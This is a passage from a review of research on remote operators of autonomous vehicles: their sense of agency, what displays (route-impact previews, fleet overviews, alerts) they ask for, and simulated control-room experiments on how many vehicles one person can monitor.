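At α = 0 the person chose the direction of movement, and at α = 1 the robot chose it, although it moved only while the person was using the joystick. Each participant tried α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 without knowing the setting, and used a five-point scale to rate four statements about causing and controlling the movement.

As α rose, scores on all four statements fell and the arm took shorter paths. Over the 120 trials, people who reported more agency tended to have longer, and so worse, paths (r = 0.52). α drove both, so the correlation doesn't show that felt agency spoils performance. The robot had the can's location and aimed straight at it, so giving its command more weight shortened the path almost by design. The 120 trials came from only 24 people, which makes the correlation look more certain than it is. The trade-off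 wasn't strict, since in some trials at high α the path was close to the best possible and the agency score was still above the midpoint.

Collier and colleagues also calculated the angle between the direction a person asked for and the direction the arm took. Larger angles went with lower agency scores, as the comparison account predicts. For a remote operator, the nearest equivalent might be the difference between the detour they drew and the one the vehicle drove.

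More automation can increase people's sense of agency, but there seems to be a limit. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants used two keys to bring a moving dot into a square. When the computer kept the dot from moving away from the goal without their knowledge, they performed better and felt more in control, although it was ignoring some of their key presses. Pagliari and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which agency rose even when participants knew about the help. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) reports earlier findings that assistance raises agency at low and medium levels but lowers it once the machine does more than about 90% of the work, because people can no longer credit themselves with the result.

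The kind of help also matters. Pagliari and colleagues describe a study in which operators' sense of agency stayed high when a machine smoothed their path but dropped sharply when it steered toward the goal, as Collier's robot did. Remote assistance is near the far end of both scales. One of Tener and Lanir's participants felt less control with discrete commands than with a wheel and pedals, which would fit this pattern.

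### Showing what the machine will do next

A route-impact display partly shows what the vehicle will do, and a few experiments have tested messages of this kind. The closest work is *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, by Le Goff, Rey and colleagues. In two experiments, people supervised an aircraft while receiving messages about what the system was about to do. The messages improved performance and made people more willing to accept the system's actions. Pagliari and colleagues report that the messages also raised the sense of control.

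An earlier experiment at ONERA found no such benefit. Participants supervised a simulated robot that steered itself around obstacles to a target, and they could adjust its speed and direction. The researchers varied how much authority the participant had (30%, 50% or 70%), how long the robot took to respond (400 or 1000 milliseconds), and whether the screen showed the automation's commands. Felt control depended on authority and on how well the task went, but response time and the display of commands made no difference. Berberian and colleagues describe this as a preliminary experiment in their 2012 review and give few details, so it is hard to tell whether the display had no effect or the study was too small to detect one.

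Vantrepotte and colleagues tested whether displaying a system's confidence in its own choice affects people's sense of agency. Thirty-four participants had to avoid a moving cloud of dots by going left or right, and on some trials the computer chose for them. Participants estimated the time between the response and a sound, and their estimates indicated more agency when the system displayed its confidence. An earlier related study, *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions*, found that extra information about the system's decision was associated with stronger agency and better performance. Vantrepotte and colleagues measured agency by the raw error in people's estimates, a practice Kong and colleagues criticise. Because the experiment compared the same people with and without the confidence display, a general tendency to misjudge time can't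 explain the difference, but the effort of reading an extra number might.

In another of Chen and Zhang's experiments, 51 students saw warnings when a balloon was about halfway to bursting. They rated their control at 3.91 out of 7 when the warning appeared on 80% of trials, and 3.46 when it appeared on 20%. With the more frequent warnings, they also let the balloons grow further, to 37.4 pumps on average instead of 32.5, with no detectable rise in the number that burst. Chen and Zhang argue that the students took more risk partly because they felt more in control. But the students gave their ratings after each balloon, so collecting a large sum may have made them feel more in control.

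### What this predicts for reroutes and fleets

The predictions that follow are inferences. Nobody in these experiments rerouted a vehicle or watched a fleet.

An accurate route-impact display should strengthen the operator's judgement of agency. Without one, the operator at the roadblock has only a vague idea that the detour will take longer, which fits almost any arrival time. If the display shows a delay of 6 minutes and the shuttle arrives 6 minutes late, the result matches a definite expectation. But if the shuttle arrives 14 minutes late, the mismatch is clear, and the operator might feel less control than one who saw no estimate.

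How the screen presents the choice should also matter. An operator who compares two routes and picks one is giving a specific command, like the participants who pressed an arrow key. An operator who presses "Confirm" on a route the software recommends has the same information but a smaller part in the decision, and having a smaller part lowered both measures in the aircraft study. But a recommendation also makes the choice easier, and easier choices tend to raise felt control. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

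An immediate "Rerouting" acknowledgement could make an operator feel in control even if the shuttle then rejects the manoeuvre. Didion and colleagues recommend designs that slow people down and make them think about their responsibility. A preview that the operator has to read before confirming might do this, though it would add a few seconds.

The case for fleet overviews is weaker. An operator with twenty shuttles on the map caused almost none of their movement, and the comparison account gives no reason to expect a sense of agency from watching it. On Wegner's theory, an overview may even reduce that sense by revealing other causes, such as a dispatcher's schedule change or a vehicle's own replanning. An overview could still help operators see the results of their own interventions. An operator who has moved on to the next request may never learn whether the first shuttle got past the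 police, and so can't compare the result with what they expected. An overview that marked recently assisted vehicles would show the result, probably better than a plain map would.

Alternatively, operators who ask for the big picture may mean something else by control. Participants in these experiments rated whether they had caused or controlled a particular event. Operators who say a map of the fleet makes them feel in control may mean they feel informed, or ready for the next problem. A fleet overview could produce that feeling without changing how they would answer any of the laboratory questions.

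### From milliseconds to minutes

All of these predictions apply findings from short delays to much longer ones. Didion and colleagues used delays of no more than 700 milliseconds, and the longest in the aircraft study was 2.25 seconds. Researchers have reported binding at delays of up to 4 seconds. In the roadblock example, the shuttle reaches the end of its route 16 minutes after it takes the detour, which is 240 times as long as the 4-second delay.

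Extrapolating from the shorter delays to 16 minutes would not help, because studies disagree on how agency changes with delay. Pagliari and colleagues cite many studies in which agency weakened as the delay grew. The aircraft study found its effect only at the longer delays, and *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* (2024) notes reports of a U-shaped pattern whose turning point varies between studies. Over 16 minutes, traffic lights, passengers and other vehicles can also affect the outcome, and the operator may be busy with something else.

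Binding is unlikely to work as a measure over 16 minutes. It is a difference of tens or hundreds of milliseconds, and an operator's impression of how long the 16 minutes lasted would depend far more on boredom, workload and whether they could see a clock. The remaining option is ratings, but Vantrepotte and colleagues avoided them because people may rationalise after the event or give the answer that makes them look good. The simulator drivers who felt most in control were also not the quickest to react.

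Experience may also affect operators' sense of control. Most of the participants were students, volunteers from online platforms or other people new to the task. According to *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025), binding weakens as people learn a task, while better performance tends to go with stronger reports of agency. Experienced operators might therefore show weaker binding but report more agency than the people in these experiments.

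Researchers could test the comparison account directly by giving trained operators the same simulated roadblocks with an accurate preview, a preview that is 8 minutes too optimistic, or no preview, and asking them to rate how much control they felt once the shuttle has arrived. If the account holds over minutes, ratings should be highest with the accurate preview and lowest with the optimistic one, even when the shuttle arrives at the same time in all three conditions.

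## What operators say gives them control

The idea that operators want a bigger picture comes from interviews and usability sessions, in which people who know the work try an interface and talk about it. The studies described here are small, and none involved more than 16 people with professional experience of remote operation, control rooms or the vehicles themselves. But they record what operators mean by control, which the laboratory experiments leave out.

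### Fourteen people and 175 screens

Tener and Lanir tested a tablet interface made of 175 linked screens. It looked like a working system but responded only where they had prepared a response. The screens covered three scenarios: a police roadblock, a junction where the vehicle has to merge into heavy traffic, and an obstacle such as a tree across the road. Operators could choose from commands like "Bypass from Left" and "Progress Slowly", which came from the pair's earlier work, *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

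Fourteen people took part in Zoom sessions that lasted 90 minutes on average. They explored the screens while thinking aloud, then resolved all three scenarios using different commands. Afterwards they filled in two questionnaires and gave an interview. Tener and Lanir grouped similar comments and recorded who had made them, so readers can trace most requests to individuals.

Twelve of the participants had extensive experience with unmanned ground vehicles, and the other two had developed remote operation systems in close contact with operators. At least eight had operated or commanded a vehicle in an army, some of them for border protection. Someone who has steered a single patrol vehicle along a border may see the job differently from someone who has worked with a fleet of shuttles.

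### Who asked for what

Tener and Lanir identify participants by number. These are the remarks that bear most closely on felt control and operational context:

| Request or remark | Participants |
|---|---|
| The map gives her a feeling of control | RO1 |
| A small map next to the video at all times | RO6 |
| A map that the operator can explore | RO1, RO6, RO8, RO12, RO13 |
| A view of the fleet | RO6, RO11 |
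| New time and distance to the destination when rerouting | RO1, RO2 |
| Less feeling of control with discrete commands | RO10 |
| Cameras that the operator can steer | RO6, RO7, RO8, RO13, RO14 |

Tener and Lanir write in their main text only that "participants" wanted to know how a reroute would affect the arrival time and the route, but in their appendix they attribute the request to two people. The route-impact display, like the fleet overview, therefore had two advocates among the 14 participants. Others may have wanted these displays too, since Tener and Lanir collected comments rather than polling everyone on each idea.

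The two people who wanted to see the fleet had unusual backgrounds for this group. RO6 led a programme and had spent three years developing remotely operated shuttles and buses. RO11 was a senior engineer who had spent five years connecting a fleet management system to automated vehicles. None of the eight participants with army experience is reported as asking for a fleet view. RO1, who repeatedly said that the map made her feel in control, had operated an army vehicle that could follow a route she defined.

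Tener and Lanir acknowledge that participants tended to prefer systems they had used before. Familiarity makes people feel in control because they know what to do with a display they have used for years. But a new operator who has never worked with a fleet screen would not have that familiarity.

RO11 also wanted more than a view of the fleet. She was used to seeing all the vehicles first, then selecting one and connecting to it. Tener and Lanir's concept doesn't let the operator choose a vehicle. Adding a view-only fleet overview would give her the information she was used to, but not the ability to act on it. If an experiment found that a view-only map had no effect on felt control, RO11 could still be right about her own screen.

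### Their advice about queues

Tener and Lanir recommend showing operators the operational context, such as a queue of all the operator's tasks and a map of a larger area. They later warn that a queue of vehicles waiting for help, which RO11 had suggested, might distract the operator and suit a manager better. The advice is consistent if the first queue contains only the operator's own tasks and the second contains everyone's, but they don't make this distinction. The warning fits the division between fleet manager and remote operator that Wolf and colleagues propose.

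Three participants said the video was so dominant that an operator could miss a warning at the edge of the screen. One of them, RO2, had also asked for the new time and distance after a reroute. Tener and Lanir advise designers to keep elements at the edge to a minimum and, where appropriate, to place information on top of the video. A short message such as "6 minutes later" would fit there, but a map of twenty shuttles would probably cover the street the operator is trying to see.

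### Control over a single vehicle

Some complaints that Tener and Lanir discuss under other headings were about control. Five participants wanted a clearer version of the "Progress Slowly" command. RO6 couldn't tell whether the vehicle would creep forward until something stopped it or move a fixed distance, and he suggested that the screen show the distance. Like a route-impact display, but on a smaller scale, this would show the operator what a command will do before he gives it.

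At the busy junction, four participants preferred a steering wheel and pedals. RO4 wanted the vehicle to carry out her action immediately and to let her change it, for instance if a motorcycle appeared. More information about the fleet would not meet that need. She also objected to drawing a new path on the map, because the path stays fixed while the traffic moves.

All but one of the participants considered discrete commands a realistic and desirable way to guide a vehicle. The exception, RO13, thought they could work only where every vehicle was autonomous. RO10 approved of the commands even though they made her feel less in control. She may have thought the loss was worth it, or that it mattered only in some situations.

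Tener and Lanir added a virtual red wall to strengthen operators' sense of control, but 11 of the 14 participants didn't understand it. Participants suggested alternatives such as a red border around the whole scene, or turning the vehicle's projected green path red. A display can't give operators the intended sense of control if they don't understand it, and designers may not discover the problem until they watch people use it.

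Participants were also judging control from still images. They could not draw a route freely or estimate the speed of other vehicles, and Tener and Lanir note that the lack of live feedback made it hard to follow who was in control at each point. Participants' remarks about feeling in control must therefore draw partly on memories of other systems and partly on guesses about how a finished version would behave.

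### The questionnaire scores

The usability questionnaire runs from 1 to 7, and lower scores are better. Tener and Lanir compared their results with average scores from 21 other studies.

| Scale | Mean (standard deviation) | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.775 (1.175) | 2.82 |
| System usefulness | 2.357 (1.046) | 2.80 |
| Information quality | 3.464 (1.345) | 3.02 |
| Interface quality | 2.714 (1.264) | 2.49 |

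Participants rated the system as more useful than the benchmark, but its information and interface as worse. The poor score for information quality could come from the missing fleet view and arrival times, or just as easily from confusing symbols. Eleven people mistook the microphone button for a mute button, and six mistook the map icon for a full-screen icon.

The differences are also small for a group of 14. If the standard deviations describe the spread between participants, the 95% confidence intervals, about 2.7 to 4.2 for information quality and about 1.8 to 3.0 for usefulness, both include their benchmarks. Tener and Lanir also dropped two questions that did not apply to a click-through prototype, so the comparison isn't exact.

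On the second questionnaire, which measures acceptance from −2 to 2, the prototype scored 0.885 for usefulness and 1.053 for satisfaction. Neither questionnaire measures sense of control. The prototype that participants rated also lacked the displays they asked for, so the scores can't show whether those displays would help.

### When arrival times are not enough

An operator with ten trucks has more reason to think about the wider operation. *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of this job with 15 employees of the truck maker Scania. Eleven worked on research and development for automated or remotely operated vehicles, one was a control room operator at a testing facility, and one managed a fleet of ordinary trucks. Most therefore knew the technology better than the daily work of a control centre.

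The trucks travelled on a public road between two hubs. Participants had to respond to alerts and keep the trucks evenly spaced, which they could do by delaying a truck at either hub. They faced five events. Roadworks slowed some trucks but needed no action. Another truck needed permission to cross the side line to pass a bathtub in the road. A truck with a failing sensor needed an order to stop safely. In the other two events, the participant moved to a second desk to drive the truck, once through a puddle that the sensors could not assess and once to a loading bay.

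The screen already listed each truck's speed, destination, estimated arrival time and deviation from schedule, but participants wanted more assurance before they changed anything. They asked for recommendations and for a forecast of how a change would affect the whole operation, such as whether it would cause lost deliveries.

An invented example shows why the existing list might leave them unsure. Truck B is 6 minutes behind truck A, and truck C is 14 minutes behind truck B. Holding B for 4 minutes makes both gaps 10 minutes. Participants had to do this kind of arithmetic themselves, and some thought the software could have done it. But B will now reach the other hub 4 minutes late, and the list does not show whether it will lose its place at the loading dock or hold up another truck. Live arrival times cannot replace a route-impact display because they describe only the current plan, and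 the participant needs to know what would happen after the change.

This request is similar to the one RO1 and RO2 made, but the two research teams interpret it differently. Tener and Lanir discuss it as a way to increase the feeling of control. Andersson and colleagues connect it with anticipating what comes next, which is part of situation awareness. Their participants asked for assurance and for tools to predict effects. The label "feeling of control" may therefore partly reflect how researchers sort comments into themes, and an experiment that measured only felt control could miss the benefit the truck participants wanted.

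*Introducing ROADS*, which shares an author with the truck study, describes the feedback from that project as a lack of information for consciously controlling a vehicle. Its examples, a full view of the vehicle's surroundings and knowing when the automation can take over again, both concern a single truck. The same sessions therefore produced requests about individual trucks as well as the fleet, and a fleet-wide forecast would not help a participant who can't see what is beside the truck.

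Showing participants more information did not guarantee that they noticed it. Several missed incoming alerts, which appeared at the top of the screen with a sound and disappeared after a few seconds. The alerts did, however, stay in a list until the participant dealt with them. Participants also wanted the system to rank alerts so that they would know when to switch tasks. Andersson and colleagues argue that the ranking has to be based on the whole operation, because a truck stuck at the entrance to a hub quickly holds up others.

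### Map or schematic

The Scania participants had a geographical map and a schematic that showed how far apart the trucks were in time. Most appreciated the schematic and gave it higher priority than the map, though some had questions about how to read it. Several said they hardly used the map. In Tener and Lanir's study, by contrast, five people wanted to explore the map, and RO1 linked it to her sense of control.

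The difference in tasks explains much of this. The Scania participants had to keep an even flow, and distance on the map was a poor guide to it because the trucks drove much more slowly in the hubs than on the road. A one-kilometre gap looks the same on the map whether a truck covers it in 45 seconds at 80 kilometres an hour or in 6 minutes at 10 kilometres an hour. The trucks also kept to a known route, so participants had little reason to wonder where they were.

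Tener and Lanir's participants dealt with one vehicle at a time and entered each scene without knowing what had led up to it. They had no timetable to keep and no other vehicles to space out. They asked where the vehicle was, what lay beyond the camera's view and where else it could go, which they could learn from a map but not from a schematic of time gaps.

Participants' backgrounds may also have contributed. RO1 had used routes to guide a vehicle, while many of the Scania participants developed automated trucks and may have been more comfortable with an abstract diagram. The studies can't separate the effect of background from that of task, because each gave one kind of person one kind of job. Only Andersson and colleagues offered both displays, and they didn't ask participants to choose a detour. A participant keeping trucks evenly spaced might well have turned to the map if a road had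 closed.

*Introducing ROADS* indirectly supports the explanation by task. Its researchers left overview maps out of their experiment because the vehicles only had to get through one set of roadworks and no other location mattered, but they considered such maps relevant to real operations. For the shuttle at the roadblock, the operator might need a map to find a detour and a schematic to see how it would affect the spacing of the shuttles behind.

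### Control-centre staff and other experts

Kettwich and colleagues showed the German Aerospace Center's prototype to twelve professionals by video conference, in sessions of about 75 minutes. The participants had at least four years' experience in public transport control centres, so they were closer to the future users of a shuttle interface than Scania's developers were. On average, they rated the importance of the information on the map screen at 4.48 out of 5. But when asked to name features they liked, they mentioned the screen for disturbances 14 times and the map view only once.

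People can easily give high ratings when a researcher asks about each item in turn. Their open answers may be closer to what held their attention, but those answers also depend on the incidents they faced, and the main task in this study was dealing with disturbances. Participants also had no schematic to compare with the map. Several wanted the vehicle's exact position, down to the nearest building number. Kettwich and colleagues suggest adding street names, landmarks and intersections, which would help control-centre staff relate the screen to what they already know about their city.

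Kettwich and colleagues' redesign also includes a quick overview of the whole fleet's state, to replace many separate details about each shuttle. Unlike most requests in the other studies, this would remove information as well as add it. Demand for it is hard to judge. They write that they chose improvements from the most frequent and urgent comments, but only one person mentioned "the overall system state", the closest match among the missing information they describe.

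Participants rated usability and acceptance above the midpoint of their scales, and workload below it. Their situation awareness did not differ significantly from the midpoint in any of the three incidents. Participants tried only one interface, so these results can't show whether the map or any other screen helped. Kettwich and colleagues assessed seven criteria, but felt control was not one of them. The aims of *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), a later study of the same line of design, include performance, situation awareness and workload, but not felt control.

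Another group of nine experts, who had described how a remote assistance session ends with the operator monitoring the vehicle, also rated what an operator needs to see at each stage. Some rated these needs for remote driving and others for remote assistance, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). They considered maps, routes and trip information more important for assistance, and traffic signs and highlighted objects more important for driving. This fits the comparison between the map and the schematic, since an assistant chooses where the vehicle should go while a driver must avoid what is immediately ahead. One expert thought remote operation would be profitable only if operators used their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet. This is a financial reason for a fleet overview, unrelated to operators' sense of control.

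Thirty-six people with no experience of remote operation then tried an interface based on these ratings. When they sorted the same items by importance, they ranked routing information lower than the experts had. They had only guided a vehicle past a problem by clicking points on the road, so they didn't need it. The experts might have been thinking of a full working day. The experts were nine people in two groups, so a few from logistics or passenger transport could have shifted the average ratings.

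### What working remote drivers describe

Professional remote drivers describe control in more physical terms. Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 remote drivers at five companies and conducted four interviews for *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?* Three drivers found sound from the vehicle useful, and one said that with it "you feel you can control the car better". When the network failed, a driver could feel "completely disempowered" until the connection returned, even though the vehicle could carry out an emergency manoeuvre on its own.

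In that second case, felt and actual control both fell, since a driver with no connection can't steer. One driver said it helped to have a separate telephone link for speaking to passengers or police. With that link, the driver could still do something useful while unable to steer. The Scania participants likewise expected to be able to call roadside assistance to clear an obstacle. Neither the telephone link nor roadside assistance depends on seeing more of the fleet.

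The drivers Hardin and colleagues interviewed also considered knowing the local streets essential, because it let them concentrate on driving and prepare for difficult junctions or places with poor reception. A map could give some of this knowledge to an operator who doesn't know the area. But these drivers drove one vehicle at a time, often under heavy strain, so their answers are a poor guide to what operators assisting a fleet want.

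### The follow-up work

Tener and Lanir planned to build a working version of their interface and compare remote driving with remote assistance. People with no experience of remote operation would resolve the same scenarios both ways, while a hidden researcher acted as the assisting AI. The researchers would measure time, mental effort, situation awareness and safety. The study could show whether commands work better than a steering wheel. To learn whether a fleet overview or arrival times would improve either method, the researchers would also need to vary what was on the screen.

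The follow-up, *You, Me, and the AV* by Tener, Lanir and Boker, sets out a research agenda for communication between remote operators and people on the street. It proposes studying how different ways of communicating affect an operator's mental effort, situation awareness and efficiency, but it reports no test of operators' sense of control.

Their idea could still matter at the roadblock. In one of their examples, an operator communicates with a police officer directing traffic at a junction. If the shuttle's operator could ask an officer when the street will reopen, the answer might be more useful than the probability in a route-impact display, because it could reduce the uncertainty about the wait, which no view of the fleet can do.

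### What interviews can establish

Small studies are good for discovering needs. If one operator in ten would mention a particular need in a session, the chance that at least one of 14 participants mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. If one in four would mention it, the chance is 98%. RO6, for example, suggested a clock that shows how long a passenger has been waiting, which designers could easily have overlooked.

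The same studies are bad at measuring how common a need is. Two people out of 14 asked for a view of the fleet, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of operators who would ask for one is about 2% to 43%. That interval is valid only for a random sample, but Tener and Lanir recruited through a research consortium and then through personal contacts.

In interviews, people also used the word "control" in different ways. RO1 connected it with seeing the map. RO7 wanted complete control over what she could see. RO10 felt less in control when she gave commands instead of steering, and a remote driver felt more in control with sound from the car. A single rating of how "in control" operators felt would mix these experiences. The answers would be easier to interpret if researchers asked separately whether operators knew where the vehicle was, could predict what a command would do, could choose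 which vehicle to help and could change a decision.

Researchers need a comparison to find out whether a display has any effect, and even then people's impressions may not be enough. The 36 newcomers used two versions of their interface, one of which hid some information while the vehicle was driving itself. They finished 16% faster with the reduced version and rated it more usable, yet a third of them said they had noticed no difference between the two. Everyone used the reduced version second, so practice may explain the improvement. Tener and Lanir's study had no second version for comparison. RO11 may be right that a fleet screen would make her feel in control, but looking at it might also make her slower to notice a cyclist beside the shuttle.

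## Experiments in simulated control rooms for autonomous vehicles

In a simulated control room, researchers can count what people miss and see when they intervene unnecessarily. Several teams have done this for autonomous road vehicles, with 16 to 34 people in each experiment, varying the number of vehicles, the alerts, the controls or the screens. None of the teams reports asking participants how much control they felt, so the experiments mainly show how well people supervise and give only indirect evidence on whether a display can increase their sense of control.

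### Three, five, seven or nine vehicles

Earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to twelve. Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University argue in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025) that much of this spread arose because researchers combined watching with helping. A person who is guiding one vehicle around an obstacle can't watch the others properly, so the number they can supervise depends on how long and how difficult each intervention is. Bogg and Birrell therefore had their 24 participants only watch, assigning any vehicle that seemed to need help to an imaginary colleague.

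Each participant did four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine vehicles. Every vehicle was a video of a drive through a simulation of the Coventry area. The vehicles stopped occasionally, for about 20 seconds on average, often for an ordinary reason such as a traffic light. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle also made a longer stop that might tempt a participant to intervene, which Bogg and Birrell call a "call dilemma". The vehicle might request assistance, stay still after the light had turned green, sit behind other vehicles at a blocked junction, or stop without giving a reason. At that rate, participants met a call dilemma about every 3 minutes and 20 seconds with three vehicles and about every 67 seconds with nine.

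Participants had the best situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. They could cope with nine for a while without a significant loss of performance. With three, they tended to micro-manage, often misjudging which situations needed a person and handing vehicles over unnecessarily.

Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) adds that the participants were experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring, and that they took 13 seconds on average to respond. It describes the results for nine vehicles more negatively, saying that performance "dropped considerably". The two accounts may be compatible, since an average can fall noticeably among 24 people without the difference being statistically significant. If so, the absence of a significant loss is poor evidence that monitoring nine vehicles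 is safe. A 15-minute trial also cannot show how someone would manage five vehicles at the end of a long shift.

The micro-management matters most for felt control, because an operator with only a few vehicles might well feel more in control while supervising them worse. The university suggests that three vehicles weren't challenging enough and left some people over-alert. Alternatively, participants with three vehicles may have had more time to look at each stopped one and wonder what was wrong, while a participant with nine might not notice a harmless stop until it was over. An over-alert operator might need more to do, while someone who is wondering why a vehicle has stopped might need a better explanation on the screen.

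The layout may also have contributed. All the vehicles shared a single 50-inch screen, which the software divided into equal sections, so each video was larger in the trials with three vehicles than in those with nine. Larger pictures could have made small oddities easier to see. Participants could also hand over a vehicle without interrupting a real colleague's work. In a working control centre, an operator who kept sending colleagues to vehicles with nothing wrong would soon get complaints.

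These numbers apply to people who watch continuously, so they don't directly set a limit for services where vehicles request help and nobody watches them in between. Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) note in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* that some commercial models propose more than 30 vehicles per operator, and question whether remote operation should expand on that scale.

### When the expected alert is missing

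*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) separately analyses a second test from the same experiment. Each vehicle's section of the screen had a forward camera view, a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary, and a text message giving the reason for the stop. A coloured border summarised the vehicle's own assessment. Green meant that the vehicle was not stopped, amber that it had stopped, probably temporarily, and red that it could not determine whether it would be able to move again. The amber border came on after ten seconds at a standstill.

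Bogg and Birrell expected the amber border to help people notice vehicles in trouble. To test this, they altered one event in each trial so that a vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds without its border changing. Each participant therefore met four altered events, two call dilemmas and two distractors (stops that needed no intervention).

When the border alert they expected didn't appear, participants intervened more often, both in call dilemmas (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, Z = −2.858, p = 0.004) and in distractors, where the vehicle didn't need them (Z = −3.166, p = 0.002). If the border had worked as a warning, they would have missed more call dilemmas without it.

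Bogg and Birrell explain this with two psychological effects. The first is the Zeigarnik effect, in which unfinished tasks keep bothering people, as a stationary vehicle might bother an operator. The second is action bias, a preference for acting over waiting because acting feels more responsible. On their account, the amber border weakens both effects by making the vehicle seem aware of its situation.

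A simpler explanation is that participants handed over the vehicle because they thought something had broken. This would have been reasonable, since they had learned that green meant "not stopped", and the display contradicted itself when a vehicle still had a green border after its timer showed it had been stationary for 40 seconds. Bogg and Birrell could separate the two explanations by telling participants beforehand that the amber alert was switched off. A missing alert would then no longer suggest a fault, so any remaining rise in interventions would be better evidence of an urge to act.

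A further weakness is that each altered event was always its vehicle's last of the trial. If participants grew tired, impatient or readier to hand vehicles over during the 15 minutes, they would have intervened more in the last events even with a working alert. Bogg and Birrell compared the altered distractors with ordinary distractors of similar length, but they compared the altered call dilemmas with all the ordinary ones, which may have differed in length. Each participant's rate for the altered call dilemmas also rests on only two events, so it could only be 0, 50 or 100%, while the rate for ordinary ones rests on more than thirty. A repeat could place the altered events at random and leave the alert working in some of the last events.

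### Calming the operator, for better and worse

If the alert did cause the difference, it discouraged people from interfering with vehicles that were merely waiting, but also from acting in call dilemmas, some of which might have needed a person. Bogg and Birrell describe the alert as having both benefits and drawbacks.

Invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that 100 vehicles stop, and 10 of them need help.

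| | Without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in the 10 vehicles that need help | 9 | 7 |
| Interventions in the 90 that don't | 27 | 9 |
| Vehicles left without the help they need | 1 | 3 |

The alert prevents 18 unnecessary interventions but leaves two more vehicles stranded. It is worth having if a stranded vehicle is less than nine times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. That could be true of a shuttle in a quiet side street, but is very unlikely to be true of one stopped on a level crossing.

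Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such decisions, separates a person's willingness to act from their ability to tell the cases apart. The usual measure of that ability is:

d′ = z(share of needed cases with an intervention) − z(share of unneeded cases with an intervention)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the example, d′ is about 1.8 in both columns, so the operator with the alert is no better at recognising a vehicle in trouble, only less ready to act on a suspicion. Bogg and Birrell don't calculate d′ for their participants, so the alert they tested may have done better or worse than the one in the example. They also designed the call dilemmas to tempt people rather than to represent definite failures, and a vehicle stuck behind others at a junction may well get moving by itself. The drop in interventions there therefore doesn't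 necessarily mean that people failed to help vehicles that needed it.

They recommend that a vehicle send a reassuring message when it is working as expected and no message when its status is uncertain. This would probably direct attention to the right vehicles most of the time. The remaining danger is a vehicle that wrongly reports that it is working as expected. If its software mistakes a row of parked cars for a traffic queue, it will keep reporting a temporary stop, and the operator will have less reason than before to check.

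### How long the vehicle has been stopped

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene. The correlation between event length and the chance of an intervention was 0.828 (p < 0.001). Many participants said in interviews that the timer helped them decide.

Bogg and Birrell take this correlation as a sign of mounting psychological tension, but a longer stop also gives people more time to act. If an operator had a constant 1% chance of intervening in each second, the chance of an intervention would be 18% in a 20-second stop and about 40% in a 50-second stop, without any growth in tension. The design may also have strengthened the correlation if the calculation included both call dilemmas and distractors. The dilemmas, which were designed to tempt people to intervene, lasted 51 seconds on average, and the distractors lasted 19.

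Participants' unnecessary interventions weren't spread evenly over the reasons for stopping.

| Reason for the stop | Share of all unnecessary interventions | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers getting on or off | 53.7% | 45.2 seconds |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 seconds |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 seconds |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 seconds |

Passenger stops were the longest, which may be enough to explain their share, though the shares also depend on how often each kind of stop occurred. But participants gave another reason: they could not tell whether boarding was progressing. One said that as time passed without news, the stop began to look like a malfunction. Some suggested a camera inside the vehicle or more messages about passengers' movements.

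This is the best support in these experiments for giving operators more operational context. A message such as "second passenger boarding" would help an operator tell a slow stop from a failed one, so it could raise d′, whereas a general reassurance might only make the operator less willing to act. Nobody has tested this, and participants also told the university's researchers that too many messages became distracting. They wanted context about one vehicle and its passengers, and a map of the other eight would not have helped them decide whether a passenger was still looking for a seat.

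The vehicle's own messages had the strongest effect. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested it and left the vehicle alone 94% of the time when it didn't. They had learned what the messages meant and may simply have been following them, so these high rates may not reflect good judgement. A human monitor adds most when a vehicle needs help but doesn't request it. The 94% figure counts leaving such a vehicle alone as agreement with the vehicle, so it doesn't measure how often that decision was a mistake.

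Even a low rate of unrequested interventions can create a lot of work. If 10 of 100 stopped vehicles requested help, participants intervening at the observed rates would help about nine of those and about five of the other 90. More than a third of all interventions would then be unrequested.

### Four requests at once

*Introducing ROADS* reports an experiment in Coventry in which 23 participants guided between one and four vehicles through roadworks, but never had to solve a vehicle's problem. The vehicles' requests all arrived together, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. They could have two vehicles open on the screen but control only one at a time.

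The researchers compared three ways of guiding a vehicle. In path planning, participants picked one of up to three routes that the software suggested. In waypoint guidance, they placed points on the road for the vehicle to follow, and in trajectory guidance, they drew its path by dragging the mouse. Each participant tried every combination of method and number of requests.

Path planning performed best. Participants missed fewer requests with it than with trajectory guidance, where misses rose steeply once there were four requests. Vehicles also waited the shortest time with path planning, regardless of the number of requests. The average workload rating on a 20-point scale was 6.06 for path planning, 7.95 for waypoints and 9.74 for trajectories.

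The number of inputs explains much of this. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least three inputs to get a vehicle through the roadworks with path planning, seven with waypoints and ten with trajectories. With four vehicles and 120 seconds, that is one input every ten seconds for path planning and one every three seconds for trajectories. Participants could zoom out, so they may have needed fewer inputs, but the differences in effort were large.

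Workload also rose with the number of requests, from 5.50 for one to 9.54 for four. Vehicles waited longer too, but some of that increase was unavoidable because an operator who can control only one vehicle at a time must leave the other three waiting. An operator can help more vehicles in the same time when the software can suggest good routes. The experiment didn't test bad suggestions, and the researchers recommend keeping waypoints as an alternative.

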